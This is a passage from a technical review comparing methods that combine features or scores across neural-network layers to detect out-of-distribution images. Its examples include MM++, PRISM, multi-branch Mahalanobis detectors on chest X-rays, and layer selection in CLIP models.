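| Straight-line distance between curves | 88.8% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 95.6% | 86.9% |
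| Mahalanobis distance between curves | 82.8% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 93.5% | 80.1% |

Most of the curve method's advantage over the penultimate layer comes from Textures, and the curve method does worse than that layer on iNaturalist. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the curve method's average as 93.2% on the same network.

Mahalanobis distance is the only one of these rules that explicitly corrects for correlations between layers, and it does worst. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that standard outlier methods fail because the layer scores depend so strongly on one another, but that does not explain why straight-line distance, which ignores the dependence, does better. A more likely reason is that many OOD images lower the scores at several layers together, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such shifts.

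The curve method is weaker on transformers. On a ViT-B/16, its average AUROC was 86.8%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer. The version with Mahalanobis layer scores averaged 88.8%, but it beat the single layer only on Textures, where the AUROC rose from 87.5% to 94.9%. It was slightly worse on the other three datasets.

### Joining the features before scoring

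A layer score reduces hundreds of channels to one number, so a detector that combines these scores cannot use relations between particular channels at different depths. The alternative is to join the layers' feature vectors first and score the result once.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTED, a detector for text classifiers built on BERT and two similar transformers. TRUSTED averages a text's feature vectors over all layers and measures how central the result is among training texts with the same predicted label. It draws many random directions, finds the share of those training texts on each side of the input along each direction, and averages the smaller of the two shares over all directions. The score is near zero for outlying texts and higher for central ones.

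Colombo and colleagues report a gain of about 3 AUROC points over earlier methods, across 51,000 configurations that varied the datasets, random seeds and stages of training. However, averaging across layers requires them to have equal width, and opposite deviations at two layers cancel, as they do when X-Mahalanobis blends features.

Concatenation, or placing the feature vectors end to end, avoids both problems. For two layers, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the input's deviations from a class mean, and let $\Sigma_{11}$, $\Sigma_{12}$, $\Sigma_{21}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ be the blocks of the tied covariance of the joined vector. The squared Mahalanobis distance then splits into two parts:

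$$d = r_1^\top \Sigma_{11}^{-1} r_1 + e^\top S^{-1} e, \qquad e = r_2 - \Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1} r_1$$

where $S = \Sigma_{22} - \Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of $e$. The first part is the ordinary distance at the first layer. The second measures how far the features at the second layer are from what the first layer predicts. In the opening example, the first part is 2.25. A score of +1.5 at the first layer predicts +1.35 at the second, but the actual score is −1.5, and this gap contributes the remaining 42.75. If the layers were uncorrelated, the formula would reduce to the sum of two separate distances.

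Joining the features also forces the detector to compare every layer with the same class, which Prototype Fusion does not do.

The main difficulty is estimating the larger covariance matrix. Neighbouring layers can be nearly redundant, so some differences between their channels hardly vary. Suppose two standardised channels have a true correlation of 0.99, but the estimate from the training sample is 0.999. The estimated variance of their difference is then ten times too small, and ordinary variation in that difference contributes ten times as much to the squared distance as it should. Dividing by these small variances makes the detector sensitive both to inconsistencies between layers and to errors in the variance estimates.

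### How MM++ chooses and joins layers

MM++, the method of Hossain and colleagues, limits this problem by joining only a few layers. It always includes the penultimate layer and by default adds one earlier layer. To choose that layer, it measures how evenly the variation within classes spreads over the directions of each layer's feature space. If $\bar\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the entropy of layer $\ell$ is

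$$H_\ell = -\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and $\ln D_\ell$ if it spreads evenly over the layer's $D_\ell$ channels. MM++ divides the entropy by the number of channels and selects the layer where the result drops most from the layer before:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell-1}}{D_{\ell-1}} - \frac{H_\ell}{D_\ell}$$

On this view, a sharp drop marks a depth where the network discards variation that does not help distinguish the classes. OOD inputs lack the structure of the training classes, so the network should compress them less neatly.

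The divided entropy depends on layer width, although Hossain and colleagues describe it as independent of width. If the variance spreads perfectly evenly, the value is 0.046 for 100 channels and 0.026 for 200, so doubling the width lowers it even when the network compresses nothing. This makes no difference in a standard vision transformer, where all layers have the same width. In networks such as Swin and ConvNeXt, which widen from stage to stage, the rule may partly select for changes in width. Dividing the entropy by $\ln D_\ell$ instead would avoid this.

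MM++ scales the feature vector of each chosen layer to length 1, concatenates the vectors and computes one Mahalanobis distance. To stabilise the tied covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the joined vector, which has $D$ channels in total, it uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the training data. Shrinkage moves all the variances towards their average. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the distance in the opening example falls from 45 to 24, which is still far above the limit. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.001 would get a variance of about 0.1, so small errors there would no longer dominate the score.

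Hossain and colleagues tested these steps on a ViT-B/16, with ImageNet-LT as the ID data and corrupted ImageNet pictures as the OOD data:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer | 74.86% | 73.05% |
| Layers chosen by entropy alone, no shrinkage | 73.47% | 83.53% |
| Penultimate layer and one chosen layer, no shrinkage | 76.09% | 71.30% |
| Penultimate layer and one chosen layer, with shrinkage | 84.35% | 53.80% |

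Joining the layers without shrinkage gained only about one point over the penultimate layer alone, and shrinkage added another eight. In a separate test on ImageNet-1k, shrinkage made almost no difference to the penultimate layer alone, so it seems to matter mainly for the joined vector. But the experiment didn't test scoring the same two layers separately and adding the results, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the relation between the layers rather than just using a second one.

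Adding layers did not reliably improve detection. On the same network, AUROC fell when MM++ added a third layer and rose again only when it included more. Hossain and colleagues recommend two layers, which also keeps computation low. Preparing the MM++ detector took 55 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for Mahalanobis++.

### What MM++ detects

With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data, MM++ averaged 92.2% AUROC on the ViT-B/16, compared with 89.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 94.3% for X-Mahalanobis, which fine-tunes the network. About two-thirds of MM++'s gain over Mahalanobis++ came from the Textures dataset.

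On ImageNet-LT, the results depend on the kind of OOD data. The table gives AUROCs for the ViT-B/16 and for EVA02-S14, another transformer:

| OOD data | ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ | ViT-B/16, MM++ | EVA02-S14, Mahalanobis++ | EVA02-S14, MM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO, new classes | 90.37% | 91.34% | 88.42% | 82.06% |
| OpenImage-O, new classes | 95.81% | 96.43% | 96.08% | 87.49% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted pictures | 74.86% | 84.35% | 75.20% | 89.25% |
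| ImageNet-R, restyled pictures | 87.22% | 88.84% | 85.39% | 90.31% |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 59.52% | 60.78% | 58.35% | 65.68% |

The last three datasets contain the training classes. Hossain and colleagues call them near-OOD, but Zhang and colleagues would count them as ID. On EVA02-S14, MM++ is much better than Mahalanobis++ at detecting changes in appearance but clearly worse at detecting new classes. Its FPR95 on OpenImage-O is 67.0%, compared with 20.4% for Mahalanobis++. On this network, MM++ would suit an operator who wants a warning about degraded images, but not one who mainly wants to catch unknown objects. A higher AUROC on ImageNet-V2 isn't clearly an improvement, since that dataset consists of ordinary photographs of the training classes.

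Hossain and colleagues also tested 33 networks on these two datasets of altered pictures, ImageNet-V2 and one further variant of ImageNet. MM++ had an average AUROC of 75.95%, compared with 73.51% for Mahalanobis++, and was better on 22 of the networks. It was slightly worse on seven of the eight DeiT3 models, which are transformers trained with heavily altered images. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this training makes the layers more alike, so joining them helps less. That explanation is incomplete. Inconsistencies are easiest to detect when layers normally agree closely, so for joining to bring no benefit, the OOD inputs must also preserve most of that agreement.

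### How PRISM scores an input

PRISM, a method by Krumpl and colleagues, combines features from the whole depth of the network, using all four stages of a ResNet and every second block of a ViT-B/16. Like MM++, it scales each layer's feature vector to length 1 before concatenating the vectors, so that layers with large activations do not dominate.

It then handles the directions with low variance separately. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the joined training vectors vary most, and PRISM keeps the first 512. If $\mu$ is the mean joined vector and the columns of $W$ are the directions kept, an input $z$ splits into

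$$u = W^\top(z-\mu), \qquad r = (z-\mu) - Wu$$

The vector $u$ holds the input's coordinates along the 512 directions, and the residual $r$ is the part outside those directions. The four stages of a ResNet-50 have 3,840 channels in total, so the residual covers the other 3,328 dimensions.

PRISM computes the minimum Mahalanobis distance over classes from $u$, using class means and a tied covariance. It also computes the residual energy, which is the squared length of $r$. The score is the negative product of the two:

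$$s(x) = -\Big[\min_k\,(u-\mu_k^u)^\top\hat\Sigma_u^{-1}(u-\mu_k^u)\Big]\cdot\lVert r\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_k^u$ and $\hat\Sigma_u$ are the class means and covariance of $u$. Doubling either factor doubles the product whatever its units, so the rule needs no weight to balance them. An additive rule would need extra statistics to put them on the same scale, and it did slightly worse in tests.

The product can miss an unusual input when one of its factors is small, as the opening example shows in an extreme form. The two scores vary most along their sum, with a variance of 1.9, and least along their difference, with a variance of 0.1. If PCA keeps only the first direction, the unusual input has a projected distance of 0, because it lies entirely along the second. Its residual energy is 4.5, which is 45 times the ID average, but the product is still 0, the most familiar score possible. With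 512 directions, a real input is unlikely to match a class mean in all of them, but one with half the usual projected distance and twice the usual residual energy would still get an ordinary score.

PRISM also limits the effect of low variances within the 512 directions by adding a constant of 0.001 when it estimates the covariance. This constant is not negligible for a ResNet, where the 512 variances average less than 0.008 because each of the four layers contributes only 1 to the joined vector's squared length of 4. The constant has much the same purpose as shrinkage in MM++.

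PCA also reduces storage. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, PRISM needs about 2.7 million numbers, mostly for $W$. Separate Mahalanobis detectors at the same four stages would need about 9.4 million, and a full covariance of the joined vector would bring the total to 18.6 million. The extra running time was below 1% for batches of at least 16 images.

### PRISM on natural, medical and industrial images

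Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other post-hoc detectors on ten classification tasks. PRISM kept the same settings throughout, while they tuned the other detectors for each benchmark where the methods had settings to tune. The table gives average AUROCs for PRISM, Mahalanobis++ and GRAM, which checks the correlations between channels at each layer:

| Benchmark | GRAM | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM |
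|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, everyday photographs | 87.46% | 87.16% | 90.36% |
| OpenMIBOOD, medical images | 75.12% | 84.09% | 94.86% |
| ICONIC-444, industrial images | 97.55% | 96.12% | 96.56% |
| Average | 86.71% | 89.13% | 93.92% |

PRISM has the best overall average and Mahalanobis++ the second best. About three-quarters of the difference between them comes from the medical images. On endoscopic video, PRISM reached an AUROC of 92.6% and Mahalanobis++ 71.7%. On the near-OOD videos, which come from other procedures and instruments, they reached 85.4% and 56.5%.

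On ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, PRISM and Mahalanobis++ have almost the same average AUROC, at 89.96% and 89.88%. PRISM has the lower FPR95, at 35.4% compared with 42.3%. However, these averages include handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which Krumpl and colleagues added to the benchmark as extreme-OOD data. On the near-OOD and far-OOD groups alone, Mahalanobis++ has the higher average AUROC, at 86.6% compared with 85.2%.

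PRISM does less well when the OOD images share the style of the training data. These are the AUROCs on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD, with the best result of any detector in the comparison:

| ID data | Near-OOD data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.16% | 87.28% | 88.38% | 89.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.85% | 88.95% | 89.94% | 91.74% |
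| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.49% | 71.70% | 70.59% | 79.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.12% | 76.54% | 77.65% | 83.96% |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard | 68.32% | 75.44% | 68.82% | 75.47% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 76.73% | 86.43% | 83.39% | 86.43% |

PRISM is never the best method, and on CIFAR-100 it does worse than plain softmax confidence. Combining features across layers lets a detector use the relations between them, but it doesn't remove the variation that uninformative layers add. PRISM also does worse on one industrial task, covering food-grade products, where its AUROC is 90.1%, compared with 95.9% for GRAM and 90.5% for Mahalanobis++.

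Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the detectors on 140 combinations of task, network and OOD dataset. PRISM had an average rank of 3.0, ahead of GRAM and Mahalanobis++ at 6.3 each, and the differences were statistically significant. Many of the 140 cases reuse the same images or networks, so they are not independent and the significance test overstates the certainty, though the gap in rank is still large.

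### What each part of PRISM contributes

To see what the two factors do, Krumpl and colleagues ran each one alone. Their averages leave out the CIFAR tasks and include several networks, so they differ slightly from those above. Each cell gives AUROC first and FPR95 second:

| Benchmark | Projected distance | Residual energy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 89.94% / 38.62% | 76.39% / 58.20% | 89.88% / 35.83% |
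| Medical | 91.42% / 32.32% | 95.72% / 17.21% | 94.86% / 21.10% |
| Industrial | 95.21% / 16.05% | 93.82% / 20.30% | 95.67% / 14.02% |
| Average | 92.19% / 29.00% | 88.64% / 31.90% | 93.47% / 23.65% |

The product performs best on average, but residual energy alone is better on medical images. Residual energy depends only on the overall mean and main directions of the training data, so it uses no class labels. Much of the benefit on these images therefore comes from detecting features that rarely occur anywhere in the training set, with little need to compare inputs with class averages. On ImageNet-1k, most of the benefit comes from the distance to the class means.

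The number of directions matters little. Average AUROC stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% when PRISM kept 128, 256, 512 or 768 of them.

### Joining features compared with averaging scores

The supplement to the PRISM paper contains a more direct test of whether layers should be modelled together. Krumpl and colleagues scored the layers separately with Mahalanobis++ and averaged the results, then compared this with a single Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector:

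| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer | 88.37% | 39.44% |
| Mahalanobis++ at each layer, scores averaged | 90.12% | 32.06% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector | 92.81% | 24.84% |
| PRISM | 93.47% | 23.65% |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to length 1 | 87.87% | 36.82% |

Averaging the scores from several layers improved AUROC by 1.8 points over the penultimate layer, and joining the features added another 2.7. PCA and residual energy added only 0.7 more, so most of PRISM's advantage over averaging comes from joining the features. Without careful scaling of the joined vector, however, PRISM's AUROC fell below that of the penultimate layer alone.

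This test is better evidence for joint modelling than the comparison with 22 detectors, because most of those detectors use only late layers. But the supplement gives only overall averages, and the medical images may account for much of the gain, as they do in the main comparison. The test also changes more than the treatment of correlations. Mahalanobis distances grow with layer width, and Krumpl and colleagues do not mention standardising the layer scores before averaging them, so wide layers may have dominated the baseline. If the baseline also took the minimum over classes at each layer, it could match an input to different classes at different layers, which the joined distance does not allow.

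A stricter test would compute the distance on the joined vector twice, once with the full covariance and once with the covariances between layers set to zero. Both versions would use the same features and compare every layer with the same class, so any difference in their results would come from the covariances between layers.

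## Whether one depth can catch every kind of unfamiliar input

Combining layers makes most sense if different kinds of unfamiliar input are easiest to detect at different depths. If one depth worked best for every kind, a detector could score that layer alone. One way to test this is to keep the network and the similarity measure fixed, compute the score at each layer, and compare how well each layer's score detects each kind of input.

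### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas ran this test on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish scans showing an enlarged heart from scans showing a collapsed lung, and held back a tenth of the scans as ID test images. They made the OOD images by adding an artefact at a random position to these same scans, so the two groups differ only in the artefact. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class after every module of the network (a single operation, such as a convolution or a ReLU).

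One artefact was a grey square covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect. Detection was better at earlier layers than at later ones, and the AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer. With a white ring, the AUROC peaked at a different depth.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also combined layer scores in a weighted sum, as Lee and colleagues do. They fitted the weights separately for square and ring artefacts, and the best weights for one made detection of the other worse. Using a weighted sum therefore still means choosing which depths to favour.

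### Pacemakers and unseen sex

To test real differences between scans, Anthony and Kamnitsas labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand, noting pacemakers and other support devices. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using only scans without devices, and used scans with pacemakers as OOD data. In a separate test, they trained on men's scans and used women's scans as OOD data. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-18 and for VGG16, an older convolutional network:

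| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Unseen sex, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Equal-weight sum of several layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis, best single module | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

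At the last hidden layer, Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax confidence in all four columns. Leaving that layer out of the sum raises the AUROC by 1.4 to 6.9 points. The last row is an upper bound, because Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the best module using the OOD results.

The best depths for the two real tasks are fairly close. On ResNet-18, they are module 51 for pacemakers and module 44 for unseen sex, and on VGG16 they are modules 40 and 43, respectively. These results are strong evidence against using the last hidden layer on these scans, but weaker evidence against using any single fixed layer, since one a little before the end might have worked well for both tasks.

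### The multi-branch detector

Anthony and Kamnitsas respond to the variation in depth with a detector that keeps several scores. Their multi-branch Mahalanobis detector divides the network into four sections, or branches, at the points where the grid of activations shrinks. Within each branch $b$, it adds the layer scores $\tilde M_\ell$, standardised on the training images:

$$S_b(x) = \sum_{\ell \in L_b} \tilde M_\ell(x)$$

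Here $L_b$ is the set of modules in the branch. Each branch has its own threshold $\tau_b$, and the detector flags an input if $S_b(x) < \tau_b$ for at least one branch, so a low score at one depth is enough.

Using only the scores that follow a ReLU, ResNet-18's four branches, from earliest to deepest, had AUROCs of 63.6%, 68.8%, 71.7% and 76.2% for pacemakers. The deepest branch did slightly better than the best single module. For unseen sex, in a version that also changed the input slightly to reduce the distance, the AUROCs were 64.9%, 69.3%, 72.1% and 71.4%, with the third branch less than a point ahead of the fourth. On VGG16, the deepest branch was best for both tasks.

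Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested whether one detector could handle both tasks at once, using the ResNet-18 trained on men's scans. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR:

| Detector | Both tasks | Pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer | 67.64% | 70.37% | 64.63% |
| Sum with optimised weights | 68.14% | 70.90% | 64.89% |
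| Multi-branch | 71.40% | 75.16% | 67.26% |

The multi-branch detector gains 3.3 points over the optimised sum. However, Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned its four thresholds on the same two OOD tasks they used to compare the methods. They describe the result as a theoretical upper bound, and it does not show how well the detector would do on a kind of input that was not used to set the thresholds.

Separate thresholds also have a cost. If four independent branches each raised false alarms on 5% of ID images, the detector would flag about 19% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each branch has to limit its false alarms to about 1.3%, which means a stricter threshold. Suppose the four branch scores are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1, and every detector flags 5% of ID images. The share of OOD inputs that each one catches then depends on where the inputs are unusual:

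| OOD inputs | One branch alone | Any of four branches | Sum of four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score lower by 2.5 in one branch only | 80% if it is the right branch, 5% if not | 62% | 35% |
| Score lower by 1.25 in all four branches | 35% | 51% | 80% |

Separate thresholds do worse than a sum when an input stands out slightly at every depth, and better when it stands out at only one. In the second case, they never do as well as the branch at that depth alone, but they do much better than a branch at the wrong depth. In a real network the branches are correlated, so separate thresholds would raise fewer false alarms in total than if the branches were independent, and they could be less strict.

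### FRODO and a layer in the middle

A middle layer can also work best for X-rays that are more obviously wrong. In *FRODO* (2019), Çallı, Murphy and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect emphysema on 38,353 frontal chest X-rays. Their 14,821 OOD images were mostly side views and X-rays of other body parts, along with frontal views that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. They measured Mahalanobis distance at five depths. Detection improved up to the third, a layer with 512 channels, then declined. AUROC at the third depth was 99%, compared with 80% for softmax confidence.

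FRODO measures the distance to the average of the whole training set instead of to class averages. This probably made little difference here, because only 2% of the training scans showed emphysema, so the overall average was almost the same as the average of the larger class.

Çallı and colleagues suggest that at the third depth, the network finishes building a general description of the image and starts keeping only what the task needs. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it. They also note that the ID and OOD images came from different sources. Part of the success could therefore come from differences in equipment or processing, which earlier layers may pick up more easily.

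### One layer and all layers on brain scans

The largest comparison, *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2023), covers 20 types of OOD data and 7,796 three-dimensional brain and body scans. It used segmentation networks, which mark the parts of a brain scan that belong to a tumour instead of giving the whole image one label as a classifier does, so the results may not carry over fully to the detectors considered here.

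Lambert and colleagues took three detectors that each use one late layer and made a version of each that scores every convolutional layer and averages the scores:

- Spectrum summarises a layer's activations by their singular values, which measure how the activations spread over different directions, and finds the distance to the most similar ID scan.
- Prototypes averages the activations inside the region that the network marks as a given class, then compares the result with the average over ID scans by cosine similarity.
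- MD Pool shrinks the grid of activations by averaging and computes a Mahalanobis distance to the ID scans.

These are the AUROCs for one of the networks, an Attention U-Net, with the single-layer result first and the multi-layer result second:

| Scans | Number | Spectrum | Prototypes | MD Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially altered | 4,400 | 86% / 92% | 70% / 71% | 89% / 92% |
| Other types of scan, such as CT | 1,237 | 98% / 98% | 54% / 86% | 97% / 96% |
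| Other diseases or healthy brains | 1,564 | 59% / 92% | 86% / 98% | 28% / 58% |
| Abdomen and spine | 595 | 100% / 100% | 88% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
| All OOD scans | 7,796 | 84% / 93% | 72% / 81% | 79% / 86% |

All three detectors improved overall when they used several layers, but the gains were uneven across types of scan. For Spectrum, about two-thirds of the gain came from scans with other diseases or healthy brains. For MD Pool the share was larger, but its multi-layer version was still close to chance on those scans. Two of the three single-layer versions already detected abdomens and spines almost perfectly, so these easy examples are of little use for judging which layers matter.

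For some artefacts, using more layers made detection worse. Spectrum's AUROC fell from 66% to 57% on scans with ghosting, where faint copies of the brain appear in the image, and from 77% to 69% on scans with small changes designed to mislead the network. MD Pool's AUROC fell from 76% to 71% on scans blurred by motion. In these cases the late layer was more useful than the average layer.

Lambert and colleagues also included 74 scans of the same disease from a different hospital, which a good detector should accept. The network segmented them as well as its own test scans. Single-layer Spectrum hardly separated them from the ID scans (AUROC 56%), but multi-layer Spectrum reached 84%, so it would raise many false alarms on usable scans. The scans of other diseases also came from other collections, so some of Spectrum's large gain on them may reflect differences between scanners rather than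 diseases. Multi-layer Prototypes and MD Pool did not have this problem, with AUROCs of 48% and 40% on the scans from the other hospital.

A multi-layer version of FRODO, which averages the Mahalanobis scores of all convolutional layers, had the best overall AUROC, at 95%, and classified the scans from the other hospital as familiar. Multi-layer MD Pool also averages Mahalanobis scores but reached only 86%. The two differ mainly in pooling. FRODO reduces each channel to one number, while MD Pool keeps up to 10,000 numbers per layer and has only 200 scans for estimating their covariance. On this network, pooling mattered at least as much as using all layers instead of one.

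Using every layer beat using a single layer on all six networks for Spectrum and MD Pool, and on five for Prototypes. But each single-layer detector used a layer fixed in advance, either near the output or at the end of the network's encoder. The comparison therefore shows that averaging across layers usually beats those choices. It doesn't show whether averaging would beat the best fixed layer, or how to find that layer without first seeing the OOD scans.

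### New classes and corrupted photographs

For classifiers of everyday images, the best depth seems to depend on whether the content or the appearance has changed. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed an energy score at every layer of several networks. For activations $a_{\ell,i}$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

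$$E_\ell(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{a_{\ell,i}(x)}$$

Although this score does not use class averages, it can indicate where a network responds differently to unfamiliar images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, early layers were also good candidates. With added Gaussian noise, the score had an AUROC of 99.7% at the best hidden layer and 84.4% at the output. With changed brightness, it had an AUROC of 83.0% at the best hidden layer and 56.5% at the output.

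For new classes, Guglielmo and Masana compared the energy score at the output with the score at the best hidden layer. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k:

| ID data | OOD data | Output | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.8% | 86.1% |
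| ImageNet-1k | Near | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | Far | 89.5% | 89.8% |

Guglielmo and Masana compared energy scores from hidden layers with those from the output, using three kinds of network and four ID datasets. The best hidden layer beat the output in ten of the 12 far-OOD cases but only six of the 12 near-OOD cases. These results are biased towards the hidden layers, because they chose the best layer using the OOD test data. They also chose whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar, since some layers gave OOD images the lower energy. Where the output still won, as on CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, no hidden layer would have improved the result with this score.

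They also tried to avoid choosing a layer by combining all of an image's layer energies into one vector and measuring its distance from the nearest training vectors. On CIFAR-10, this gave AUROCs of 85.1% for near-OOD and 89.0% for far-OOD images, both lower than at the output. They conclude that layer selection remains an unsolved problem.

An older result suggests a single best depth. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training features, at each residual layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The same early layer had the lowest detection error for Tiny ImageNet, house numbers and two collections of scenes, so one OOD dataset was enough to choose the layer for all four.

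However, the best layer changed when the training data or the network changed, so a user would have to repeat the search for each classifier. The four OOD datasets may also be too alike to test whether one layer can catch every kind of unfamiliar input. None of them resembles CIFAR-10 as closely as CIFAR-100 does. If the versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN had the resizing artefacts that Zhang and colleagues describe, those artefacts could also have favoured an early layer.

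### Models trained on images and text

Some of the most recent evidence comes from vision-language models such as CLIP, which are not classifiers trained on the ID classes. In these tests, the model receives a list of class names and scores an image by its similarity to each one. The detector therefore compares the image with text instead of with the averages of training images.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues studied seven families of image models, including CLIP and ordinary supervised transformers. With a single layer, most models detected OOD images best at or near the final layer. Averaging the final layer with a few others helped some CLIP models. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the ID data, the average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7%. Almost all of that drop came from images of textures and living species, while FPR95 on SUN scenes rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. A larger CLIP model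 hardly improved, from 37.2% to 37.1%, and supervised transformers changed little.

The method partly explains the poor results of single early layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed every layer's features through the model's final step, which was trained on the last layer's features. An early layer could hold useful information that this step can't extract. Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it uses averages and a covariance estimated separately at each layer.

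The best combinations of layers also depended on the ID data. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet-1k and Pascal VOC, a smaller set of photographs of common objects. Meza De la Jara and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed set of layers is inadequate. Yet those four combinations did almost as well as the layers their method chose separately for each dataset, with an average FPR95 of 30.0% compared with 28.8%.

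The cost can be much higher in medical images. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested two medical vision-language models. With UniMedCLIP, early layers worked best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain MRI, and the final layer was best for neither. Rai and colleagues then averaged the final layer with up to three others, which they chose using ID images only. The table gives AUROCs for the final layer first and for the chosen layers second:

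| Model and ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue slides | 50.5% / 54.6% | 84.3% / 97.4% |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | 55.2% / 100.0% | 8.6% / 99.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue slides | 52.7% / 36.4% | 46.3% / 99.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | 90.4% / 97.3% | 49.0% / 100.0% |

At the final layer of UniMedCLIP, far-OOD images nearly always scored as more familiar than the brain scans, and adding other layers reversed this. The clearest sign of a conflict between depths comes from BioMedCLIP on the tissue slides, where the chosen layers made far-OOD detection almost perfect but pushed near-OOD detection well below chance.

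### Choosing a depth for a known artefact

A developer who knows what kind of artefact to expect may be able to choose a depth beforehand. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested classifiers of skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. The OOD skin photographs contained rulers, and the OOD ultrasound images contained annotations. Because their earlier work had found such artefacts easiest to detect in early layers, they used an early module for the single-layer Mahalanobis score and only the first branch of the multi-branch detector. On ResNet-18, the AUROCs were:

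| Detector | Rulers | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| Mahalanobis, early module | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| First branch | 80.7% | 77.4% |

The choice worked well for both artefacts. But the first branch had been the worst of the four for pacemakers, so a detector set up for rulers could do poorly on a different foreign object.

The effect of an artefact's colour on how easily it is detected can vary with depth. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured Mahalanobis scores throughout a ResNet-18 trained on skin photographs, with ink marks as the OOD artefact. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers, but not at all of them. A researcher who tested only a layer without this difference would have concluded that ink colour did not matter. The results are averaged over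 25 trained networks, but only 22 of the images contained red ink alone, so the exact depth at which the colours differ is less certain than the narrow spread between networks suggests.

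## Whether layer scores can be combined without examples of unfamiliar inputs

If different inputs stand out at different depths, a detector that combines layers needs a rule for weighting them. With labelled OOD images, a standard fitting procedure can choose the weights. But operators rarely have images that resemble the OOD inputs their system will encounter later, and weights fitted to dissimilar images can do worse than a single layer. The alternative is to set the rule from ID images alone. The simplest such rule is equal weighting, which Gul and colleagues use in Prototype Fusion, and several others come from statistical tests.

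### What logistic regression learns

Logistic regression models the probability that an input is ID as

$$P(\text{ID}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\right)}}$$

where $M_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ is that layer's weight and $b$ is a constant. The fit uses validation images labelled ID or OOD, and chooses the values of $b$ and $\alpha_\ell$ that make those labels most probable. Since the probability rises with the weighted sum, the detector can rank inputs by the sum alone.

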